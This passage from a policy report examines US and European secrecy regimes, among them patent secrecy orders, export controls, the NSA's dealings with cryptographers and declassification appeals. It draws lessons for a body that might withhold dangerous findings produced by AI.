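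Several checks suggest that secrecy caused the drop in citations. Orders that lasted less than a year had no effect, as expected, because the patent office at the time did not publish applications before granting them. Citations also fell among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, so the drop does not only reflect defence firms keeping quiet about their work. The effect was clearest among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who were less likely to hear of an invention informally and had more to learn from a published patent.

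The secrecy orders that the researchers studied lasted 4.1 years on average. That figure understates how long orders last, because the researchers could include only orders that the government had lifted.

### The harm that nobody can count

Neither study measures the harm that secrecy prevented. That would require knowing what a foreign army would have built from the published patents, and whether it already had the same ideas. Gross shows that technical words stayed out of print, but does not show that German engineers lacked the knowledge behind them. Researchers can estimate how many patients would have taken a delayed medicine, but they have no comparable way to count the attacks that secrecy prevented.

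Citation counts are also a poor measure of how much the lost inventions mattered. A citation from a patent for a safer aircraft counts the same as one from a patent for a deadlier explosive, and if secrecy delayed the explosive, that may have been a benefit. The studies therefore can't show whether the Act does more good than harm, but they do show that a body that withholds a finding should also expect to lose many of the later discoveries that would have built on it.

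### Inventions made by AI

The Invention Secrecy Act would miss many of an AI's most dangerous findings, because the government screens an invention only when someone applies for a patent. The government can use the Act to keep a new encryption device secret, and it imposed secrecy orders on cryptographers in 1978. But a method of breaking encryption may be pure mathematics, which is not patentable, and a company that wanted to keep the method secret would have no reason to apply.

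Inventorship rules can also keep AI discoveries from reaching the government's secrecy screeners. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. Under the patent office's November 2025 guidance, AI is a tool, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention. If a company's AI designs a new explosive that no person conceived, the company cannot get a valid patent and will probably keep the design as a trade secret. The government is therefore less likely to see an invention when AI does more of the work. In practice, though, the office normally accepts the inventors named on the form, so many inventions made largely by AI may still reach the screeners under a human name.

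AI could leave the screeners with far more work. A former patents commissioner said that only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 staff under the commissioner handle invention secrecy, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). If 36 people divided the 2025 applications equally, each would screen about 13,000. The USPTO also had 776,995 applications waiting for examination in April 2026. If AI doubled the number of filings, hurried screeners might miss a dangerous invention or refer more harmless ones to agencies that tend to be cautious. The office could use AI to help screen applications, but only on secure government computers, because both the screening list and the applications are secret. It does not currently accept electronic petitions about secrecy orders, partly because it receives so few.

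Companies might also stop applying for patents in sensitive fields. Officials worried in 1945 that a peacetime law would lead inventors to hide their inventions, and an AI company that can profit from a finding without a patent can easily avoid an order by not applying. A company that does want a patent can publish first and apply within a year, as Nestor notes, and by then an order would be too late to keep the finding secret.

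Even a prompt secrecy order would not stop other people from getting the same answer from an AI. An order that lasts four years could therefore keep the one inventor who applied for a patent silent long after others had found the same thing.

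## Export controls on technical data and the exemption for fundamental research

Governments use export controls to keep weapons and other sensitive goods from foreign rivals. The controls also cover technical data such as designs and instructions, so an American scientist may need a licence to send a paper abroad, or to explain it to a foreign student in her own laboratory. Unlike secrecy orders, which affect only people who apply for a patent, export controls can reach research that nobody plans to patent. Scientists' main protection is an exemption for research they mean to publish, so a laboratory that lets a board withhold its AI's findings could lose it.

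Export controls once applied even to ordinary scientific letters. In the 1950s, American scientists who mailed unclassified research to friends abroad had to stamp it "Export license not required", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Commerce Department relaxed these rules after the committee complained.

### The 1977 letter to cryptographers

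The NSA largely controlled cryptography in the United States until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, working without access to secret material, published the principles behind most modern encryption. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency had regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers on encryption and was about to hold a conference on the subject. He warned that publishing such research could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

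Hellman had already asked the NSA which areas of research to avoid, but its staff had refused to tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but added that "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." He advised against letting Hellman's students present their own papers. At the conference in October, two of them stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them. A letter from one government employee with no authority over the researchers had been enough to keep the students from speaking, though the government took no action.

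In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on ideas that private scientists had developed. They thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. The government did not publish this opinion, and cryptographers learned of it only when a House subcommittee released it in 1980. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the opinion and that it did not bind his agency.

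### Two secrecy orders and their reversal

In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office did not justify the order, give it an end date or tell Davida whether he could appeal. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. Inman, then the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had asked for the order, although the material had already appeared in print.

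Inman then required senior staff to review such requests. They disagreed about the next case, a cheap voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, so Inman decided it himself. He ordered secrecy because, he told *Science*, "we should err on the side of national security" in uncertain cases. After more protests, the government lifted that order in October.

Inman's rule requires secrecy in every doubtful case, and a body that judges new kinds of findings will face many of them. But the publicity made the NSA more careful. By 1980 it had cut its secrecy orders to seven, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

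### Control through research grants

The NSA also tried to influence which research received public money. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptography. The foundation's lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official who met them, agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for comment but refused secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

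In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, that it would not fund part of his research. The NSA wanted to pay for it instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him the grant in December, on condition that he report any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought these terms unnecessary and negotiated different wording for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest.

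### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first wanted a law, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, that would have let the government restrict private research on codes. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer military controls on trade and research. He then sought an agreement with the researchers.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. The group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel Daniel Schwartz, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Werner Baum, who had led Davida's university during the dispute over Davida's device, was chairman. Michael Heyman, a Berkeley law professor, became co-chairman.

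None of the members obtained a security clearance for the work. Schwartz asked the others to assume that published cryptography could sometimes endanger the country, since the NSA could not show them the evidence. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet committing to one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who edited a cryptography journal, attended as an observer. He complained that few members knew the subject and compared them to "a group of biologists" assessing physics. He also objected that some had consulted for the NSA.

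The Public Cryptography Study Group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the advice. A computing journal printed the group's report that July as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981).

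Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought the NSA was wrong about the greater danger, which was that secrecy would leave businesses without the good encryption they needed to protect themselves from electronic spying (Landau 1988, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*).

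In a 1979 speech, Inman had said that a compulsory system should cover only a small core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should have to prove its case in court, perhaps before judges with special security arrangements, and compensate anyone who lost money. These protections are stronger than those inventors have under a secrecy order. The study group's scheme relied instead on the author's freedom to refuse, as Gregory Breit's committee of physicists had in 1940.

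### How far authors complied

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found two that affected national security. It settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein estimates that the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of the researchers probably took part in the review, though he does not count those who did not.

The NSA still worried about a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough. Journals considered papers while the agency was reviewing them, so such a paper might appear before the agency could object. Its author would also have the most to gain from publishing quickly. A voluntary scheme can therefore work for years and still fail to stop the most important paper.

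Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Both may be right if the procedure formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it. The scheme suited a small group of colleagues who knew one another, whereas AI findings could come from thousands of users who are strangers to one another.

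Contact between the NSA and academics may have done some good. In January 1987 the patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. The inventors, Adi Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and already lectured on it in several countries. Landau writes that the NSA appears to have helped get the order lifted, though the agency would not confirm this.

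Inman now thinks he feared the wrong thing. Foreign governments adopted the new encryption more slowly than he had expected, and American companies later suffered because their own data was poorly protected. The NSA had undervalued the benefits of publication, and today he would ask how soon the researchers could make their systems available. Hellman was right about the need for encryption, but he regrets how he reached his decision. He recalls telling himself to "Forget about what's right" because he would never have more influence, which gave him a personal reason to undervalue the risks of publication.

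### Bernstein v. United States

The arms rules still covered encryption in the 1990s. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition and said he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and the academic paper that described it. They said the paper was exempt only after he sued.

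In 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR let people publish a program in a printed book but required a licence to put the same program on a disk or post it online where foreigners could read it.

A district court ruled for Bernstein under both sets of rules. In May 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed by two votes to one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), they held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a way of expressing scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They found three main faults:

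- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard.
- They had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, but the president had no deadline, and neither did the officials who heard appeals.
- An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would immediately harm the country, so the judges did not decide whether a finding that would do so could be suppressed. An AI's most dangerous answer would raise that question. But the faults the judges identified are a useful checklist for any body that requires permission before publication.

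The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein, reported that the government asked for a rehearing in June. According to *Bernstein v. United States*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the court agreed to rehear it with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government, and to let companies export most consumer encryption products after a technical review. Businesses had pressed for the change because foreign competitors already sold strong encryption.

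A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the disputed rules against him. As in the *Progressive* case, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. In 2000 another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were valid.

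### The two sets of rules today

American rules treat sharing technical data with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The sharing can happen in a conversation, on a screen or during a laboratory visit. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreigners. Whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the country, and most unclassified science does not need one.

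| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Main subject | Weapons and other military items | Civilian items with military uses, and less sensitive military ones |
| Country that counts for a deemed export | Every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence | The most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence |
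| Where research can qualify for the exemption | Accredited American universities and colleges | Any laboratory, including a company's |

Officials have used these powers against open scientific meetings. In February 1980 the Commerce Department barred foreign scientists from a California conference on new computer technology. It relented when the State Department intervened but still imposed conditions on what participants could share, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

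### From the Corson report to NSDD-189

Disputes like these led the National Academy of Sciences to set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the country gained more from scientific progress than from secrecy. The panel wanted most university research to be free of controls and the government to classify the small part that needed secrecy. Between the two it saw a narrow grey area, where limited restrictions made sense only if all four of these conditions held:

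- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or was a civilian technology with military uses and the research concerned how to produce it.
- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

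The last condition would rule out many attempts to withhold AI findings that rivals could reproduce.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research and forbade other restrictions on it unless a statute required them. It defined fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from work that companies or governments keep to themselves. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

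NSDD-189 states policy, but the exemption that researchers rely on is in the export regulations. To qualify under the EAR, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The test is whether they are free to publish, regardless of how dangerous the result is. This protects scientists from overcautious officials, but it also means that the exemption can cover hazardous findings and does not cover trade secrets, even harmless ones.

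### One finding in three laboratories

In a hypothetical case, an AI finds a better way to make turbine blades for jet engines, a technology on the Commerce Department's control list. The research team works in California, and one member is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa.

If a university team intends to publish a finding and nobody can block publication, the finding is exempt from export controls, so a Chinese researcher can see it before publication without a licence. The exemption does not cover any controlled data that a company, such as an engine maker, lent to the team.

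A company can also qualify under the EAR, depending largely on why it reviews papers before publication. It can briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or let an outside sponsor check that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, without losing the exemption. If managers can keep the finding as a trade secret, the exemption does not apply, and the company may need a licence before the Chinese researcher sees the answer. If she typed the question herself, she might read the answer before anyone knew a licence was needed.

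A laboratory that has agreed to government limits on publication cannot use the exemption while those limits are in force. The EAR gives more leeway to researchers who voluntarily submit their work for government review, since they can release whatever the resulting controls allow. In both cases, the findings can qualify for the exemption once the restrictions have ended.

None of these cases clearly covers an independent withholding body. If the body only gives advice, as the NSA did under the study group's scheme, researchers remain free to publish and should keep the exemption. If they sign an agreement that lets the body veto publication, they probably lose the exemption. This is likely true even if the veto is meant to protect public safety, and so is arguably neither proprietary nor for national security, because the EAR separately requires that researchers be free to publish.

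The rule therefore discourages caution, because a laboratory that accepts a binding safety review may need licences to discuss its work with foreign staff, while one that publishes everything does not. Losing the exemption matters only for findings on controlled subjects, but those are the findings a board would most want to see. The board could also have trouble including reviewers abroad, because showing such a finding to someone in Paris or Tokyo would be an export. The Commerce Department could solve much of this problem by adding independent safety reviews to the kinds of review it permits, provided they had a deadline.

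### The Dutch export licence

In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his bird-flu paper to *Science* in the United States. European Union rules required a licence to export technology that could help someone make certain dangerous viruses, and the government said the rules covered the manuscript. Fouchier considered this censorship and at first planned to publish without a licence. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days.

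Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had not needed an export licence. It relied on exemptions for information already in the public domain and for "basic scientific research", which the EU rules define as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the research had a practical aim, because Fouchier had set out to find how the H5N1 flu virus could come to spread through the air. It also thought the aim of preventing the spread of biological weapons justified reading the exemptions narrowly.

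The Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside in July 2015 without deciding what "basic scientific research" means. It held that the medical centre had no legal interest in the case because it had already received the licence. A government that allows publication can therefore avoid a ruling on its power to censor a paper, which leaves the next researcher unsure whether she needs permission.

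The American exemption depends on whether researchers are free to publish, while the European one depends on what they are trying to achieve. The European test would be awkward for an AI, because its answers to users with different aims could contain the same dangerous information. For example, a user who asked why a virus spreads might be doing basic research, while one who asked how to make it spread would have a practical aim.

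### AI models and their answers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published their weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In June 2026, however, it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

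Controls on a model are separate from controls on what it produces. The export regulations classify technical data by its subject, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. Most of a model's answers repeat published information, which is generally exempt. But if a model produced a new, unpublished method for making a controlled item, the company running the model could need a licence to send it to a user abroad. As with Restricted Data, the company and the user might not realize that the answer was controlled.

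The exemption for fundamental research could cover a university team that used the model and meant to publish. The model's developer would have a much harder time claiming it if the developer kept the answer secret. For example, a company that withholds an attack on encryption may need licences before its foreign cryptographers can study the attack, even if they don't need the security clearances that the NSA was considering in 2026.

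Someone who disagrees with a licensing decision has few ways to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes most decisions under the EAR from the ordinary law on judicial review. Applicants can appeal within the Commerce Department, and they can still bring a constitutional case, as Bernstein did. He spent eight years in court without getting a final ruling on the rules he had challenged.

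## Classified records: time limits and appeals

Patent secrecy orders and export controls can keep a finding from the public for as long as officials think necessary. For the US government's own secrets, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets rules that are stricter on paper. Every secret must have an end date, and anyone can request that it be declassified sooner. A president can replace the order at any time, but it was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, based new appeal procedures on it (ISOO, 2026).

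The order is the fullest American attempt to ensure that secrecy ends. But it covers only information that the government owns or controls, so it would not apply to most findings by a company's AI.

### From 10 years to 75

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification. If she cannot settle on a date or event within ten years, the information stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if she thinks it will stay sensitive that long. Only the identities of confidential sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can initially be classified for longer. The order that sets these rules includes the principle that "No information may remain classified indefinitely," and the Federation of American Scientists praised it for doing so.

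Automatic declassification catches what these dates miss. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt specific information, but the grounds narrow as the records age:

| Age of the record | What an agency can still keep secret |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Information in nine categories, including intelligence methods still in use, help with weapons of mass destruction and current weaknesses in important systems |
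| 50 years | The identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction; anything else only in extraordinary cases |
| 75 years | Specific information that the agency proposes and an appeals panel approves |

President Clinton created the appeals panel, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), in 1995. Its functions include approving exemptions at all three ages (ISCAP, 2017). A notice from ISOO (2026) lists the exemptions now in force.

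Automatic declassification is less automatic than its name suggests, because many old records contain information from several agencies and the National Archives cannot declassify another agency's information. It has to send the file to that agency, which may send parts of it to others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* attributes decades-long delays to these referrals.

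The same article gives the last published count of classification decisions, from 2017. Officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone repeats classified information in a new document. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so an official who sets too long a term can delay the release of hundreds of later documents.

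### A request for the war scare report

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet leaders apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The president's advisers on foreign intelligence investigated and wrote a top secret report in 1990. The National Security Archive, a private research group, asked for the report in 2004.

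Anyone can request a mandatory declassification review by describing a document well enough for the agency to find it. Under the current procedures, the agency has a year to answer. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which has 180 days to decide. After a second refusal, or if the agency misses either deadline, the requester can go to the appeals panel.

The George H. W. Bush Presidential Library held the war scare report and wanted to help, but it could not review the report without another agency, which had not finished its review. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, credit the panel with ending the delay. The Archive published the report in October 2015, eleven years after asking for it.

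The report concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and that intelligence assessments given to President Reagan had understated the danger. The version of one assessment that officials gave NATO allies left out the exercise. Secrecy had therefore hidden a serious mistake as well as protecting intelligence sources. The panel kept most of the intercepted communications secret, so it could release the criticism without revealing everything the agencies wanted to protect.

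An agency head who loses before the panel has 60 days to appeal to the president. In November 2020 the panel ruled on 26 documents from the 9/11 Commission, but the documents stayed secret until the 60 days had passed (ISOO, *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP*, 2021).

Requesters have deadlines too. Fernandes, a requester, appealed to the FBI in August 2021 and received no decision. He appealed to ISCAP in December 2023, but the panel rejected his appeal because he should have filed it between 20 February and 21 April 2022. He could no longer take the FBI's delay to ISCAP, though the FBI's own appeal process remained open.

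### Who sits on the panel, and how it votes

The panel's members represent the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security adviser. The CIA can add a temporary voting member when the panel considers CIA information. No member comes from outside the government. The panel's bylaws, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require a majority of the members present to overrule an agency, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote for secrecy.

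ISCAP has overruled agencies surprisingly often for a body made up of officials. The totals to 2015 below come from Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a post on the National Security Archive's blog. Those for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 come from ISCAP (2019), and those for 2024 from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Share released at least in part |
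|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | About 1,100 | About 600 | 75% |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

Unredacted credits the panel's majority rule. The agency that wants to keep a secret has at most one vote, and the other members have little reason to protect it from embarrassment. From 2003 the intelligence agencies could veto the panel's decisions, but the 2009 order abolished the veto.

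These figures do not mean that three-quarters of all American secrets are unnecessary. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, and they presumably choose documents whose secrecy looks hard to defend. A document also counts as released in part even if the panel releases only a few lines. But the agencies had refused to release many of these documents even after an internal appeal, and other officials with access to the same secrets then disagreed with the agencies.

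### The backlog

The panel had 221 appeals waiting in 2010, 1,286 in 2019 and more than 1,200 in August 2026. It decided 49 appeals in 2010 but only 14 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would need more than 80 years to rule on the appeals now waiting, although it also closed 44 that year without a ruling, because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them.

Appeals can take so long that some requesters may die before they get an answer. In August 2026, ISOO (2026) announced the release of 38 documents, none newer than 1975, from an appeal numbered 2008-026. Another appeal, from 2012, ended in March 2026 with the release of a Soviet military directive from 1977. The panel can declassify a document but cannot override an act of Congress, so the CIA could still withhold some of the information under a separate statute, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeal 2012-003* (2026).

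More than half of the pending appeals reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The procedures issued in August 2026 let the panel send these cases back to the agency, which then has its original time limit again, either a year or 180 days. The procedures set no penalty for missing the second deadline.

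The reform's plan to apply rulings more widely looks more useful. The panel's staff will look for appeals that raise the same question so that one ruling can settle several. Agencies must then change their classification guides to match the ruling, and ISOO's inspectors will help check that they have done so. If this works, a few rulings could lead to the release of far more documents than those in dispute.

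ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026) reports that the panel kept a 1963 telegram secret this year under the 50-year exemption for human intelligence. In two other cases, the panel let the CIA refuse to say whether any records existed. Those refusals come close to Pozen's idea of a deep secret, though the requesters know that a panel outside the CIA considered their appeals.

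### Why judges defer to agencies

Someone who wants a secret record can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1974 Congress, overriding President Ford's veto, let judges examine classified documents in private and decide whether they should stay secret. In practice, judges usually accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is reasonably detailed and plausible, and rarely consider whether they would have made the same decision.

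One reason is that, according to a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, the president's authority over national security information comes from the constitutional role of commander in chief. In *Muhammad Husayn v. Gates* (2023), a federal court quoted earlier rulings that the government has a "compelling interest" in protecting such information.

Judges also doubt their own ability to predict harm. A name or date that looks harmless may be useful to a foreign spy who has related information, and a judge does not know what the spy already has. The Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, its programme of experiments in controlling human behaviour. The requester struggles to rebut the agency's case because the agency can show its evidence to the judge alone. Judges, like other reviewers, also risk more blame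 for wrongly releasing a record than for wrongly withholding one.

The war scare researchers had less success in court than they had with the panel. In 2021 the National Security Archive asked the CIA for a related memo that the State Department had already printed in an official history. The CIA refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. The State Department then republished the volume without the war scare records, apparently the first time it had withdrawn published documents from that series.

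An agency's case for withholding a record does not necessarily weaken as the record ages. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes an appeals court ruling that let the NSA withhold a report on the 1967 attack on the USS Liberty, an American spy ship. As the headline suggests, the decision depended on what Congress had exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, so the court could rule for the NSA without finding that the report was still dangerous.

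Some deference is sensible, since a judge with a few hours and no background in intelligence could easily get a hard case wrong. But deference also means a lawsuit mainly tests whether the agency has given an acceptable reason. The appeals panel judges for itself whether the information should stay secret, and its members know enough to recognize a weak excuse.

### Advice on volume and machine review

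Congress has also brought in outsiders, but usually without the power to decide. The Public Interest Declassification Board, created in 2000, has nine members, five appointed by the president and four by congressional leaders. According to Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), they must be leading figures in fields such as history, law, national security and archives. The board can recommend that the president release particular records. In 2026 it pressed for the release of two sets of 9/11 Commission records, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*.

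The Public Interest Declassification Board has long warned that people cannot review digital records one page at a time. In 2020 it urged agencies to use AI and other software to sort the records, and in 2025 its members again made AI-assisted declassification one of their main subjects.

The State Department began testing such a system on diplomatic cables in 2022 and had reviewed 450,000 of them by June 2024. The Defense Department, whose stock of classified material is also growing, began introducing a new system in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). The same month, the board discussed a briefing on the Air Force's automated classification system (*PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*).

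Software is probably the only way to review this many records, but it can repeat one mistake thousands of times. A program that wrongly cleared one cable in every thousand would make 450 errors in a batch of 450,000. A program trained on past decisions might also reproduce the reviewers' excessive caution. The safest approach is for software to pick out the clearly harmless records, and for people to check a sample of those and review the doubtful ones.

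### The Assassination Records Review Board

In 1992 Congress gave outsiders real power over the release of government records, but only those on President Kennedy's assassination in 1963. Oliver Stone's film *JFK* had revived suspicions that the government was hiding the truth about the murder. Congress responded with a law on releasing the records, which created the Assassination Records Review Board.

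The president chose its five members after considering names from four professional associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them. None could be a current government employee. The members were a lawyer, an archivist and three historians, and they received security clearances so they could read all the records.

The law presumed that every record should be public immediately. An agency that wanted to delay a record's release had to produce clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm, such as danger to a living informant. If the board rejected the evidence, it could order disclosure, and only the president could overrule it. If the board accepted a delay, it had to explain why and say when or under what conditions the record should be released.

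Between 1994 and 1998 the board voted on more than 27,000 documents. Agencies agreed to release another 33,000 without a vote, probably in many cases because they expected to lose. The appeals panel decided fewer than a tenth as many documents in its first two decades. The comparison is unfair to the panel, whose members have other jobs and receive appeals on every subject, while the board had a full-time staff and dealt with records about one event. But the board also had considerable legal advantages, since its members had no agency to protect and an agency had to release a document if it failed to justify withholding it.

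### How presidents postponed the deadline

The 1992 law also set a final deadline for full release of October 2017, 25 years after it was enacted. A president could postpone it for particular records only to prevent an "identifiable harm" to defence, intelligence or foreign relations that outweighed the public interest in disclosure. According to court papers published by the Mary Ferrell Foundation (2024), which sued over the delays, presidents Trump and Biden made five such postponements. In January 2025 Trump ordered a full release, and the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages that March.

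Most of the collection had been public for years by 2017, so the law largely achieved its purpose. But the deadline failed for the records agencies most wanted to withhold. The board had closed 19 years earlier, leaving no independent body to test the agencies' claims, and nobody had both the knowledge and the power to enforce the law's strict standard for harm. The agencies took their case to the president, who could postpone release as many times as he liked.

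The withholding ended only when one president wanted it to, and the release was rushed. The published pages included the Social Security numbers of living people, which reviewers could have removed in a few more weeks without hiding anything about the assassination. When officials expect to postpone a deadline, they have little reason to prepare for it, which can lead to careless releases as well as long delays.

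### Do dangerous findings become safer with age?

The main objection to applying such limits to hazardous findings is that those findings may never become safe. Most of the records described here concern what governments did, and they usually become less sensitive as informants die and negotiations end. A method for making a virus spread would work as well in 2051 as in 2026, and cheaper equipment might by then let many more people use it, so releasing it after 25 years could do more harm than releasing it at once.

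Executive Order 13526 partly accommodates this objection. It allows agencies to keep information classified after 25 years if it would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and after 50 years if it would reveal key design concepts for those weapons. Restricted Data, the separate legal category for nuclear secrets, is never automatically declassified.

Events, rather than the passage of time, sometimes make dangerous knowledge less dangerous. A software flaw matters much less once most users have installed the patch, and a new vaccine may make a virus easier to stop. If several other laboratories publish the same finding, keeping it secret no longer protects anyone. The order already lets officials choose an event instead of a date, and a body that withholds AI findings could do the same. It would also need a fallback date in case the event never happens or goes unnoticed.

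A sunset clause also need not force release. When the date arrives, those who want to keep the secret must explain what harm it still prevents, and they may well succeed. How well this works depends on who judges the explanation. An agency that renews its own patent secrecy orders every year has little reason to reconsider, whereas an agency that wants an unusual exemption at 50 years must persuade a panel on which other agencies hold most of the votes.

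It is harder to decide what should happen if nobody acts by the deadline. For ordinary records, automatic release is a good rule because officials who delay lose the chance to withhold the record. For a weapon design it would be reckless, since the design could end up online because someone lost a form. A safer rule would pass the case to a second body, which would have to decide by a fixed date and publicly announce that the first had missed its deadline.

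Frequent reviews increase the chance of a wrongful release, which can't be undone. Suppose each review of a dangerous finding has a 2% chance of releasing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful release over 25 years is about 40% with annual reviews and 10% with reviews every five years. The difference would be smaller if reviewers kept seeing the same evidence and reaching the same conclusion. A board could also reduce the risk by requiring two separate groups to approve the release of its most dangerous findings.

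Long intervals between reviews do harm when the secret could save lives. A medical finding such as the cure in the earlier example needs a review within months, even if a weapon design with no peaceful use can wait for years.

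## Drug approval: the measured cost of holding back treatments

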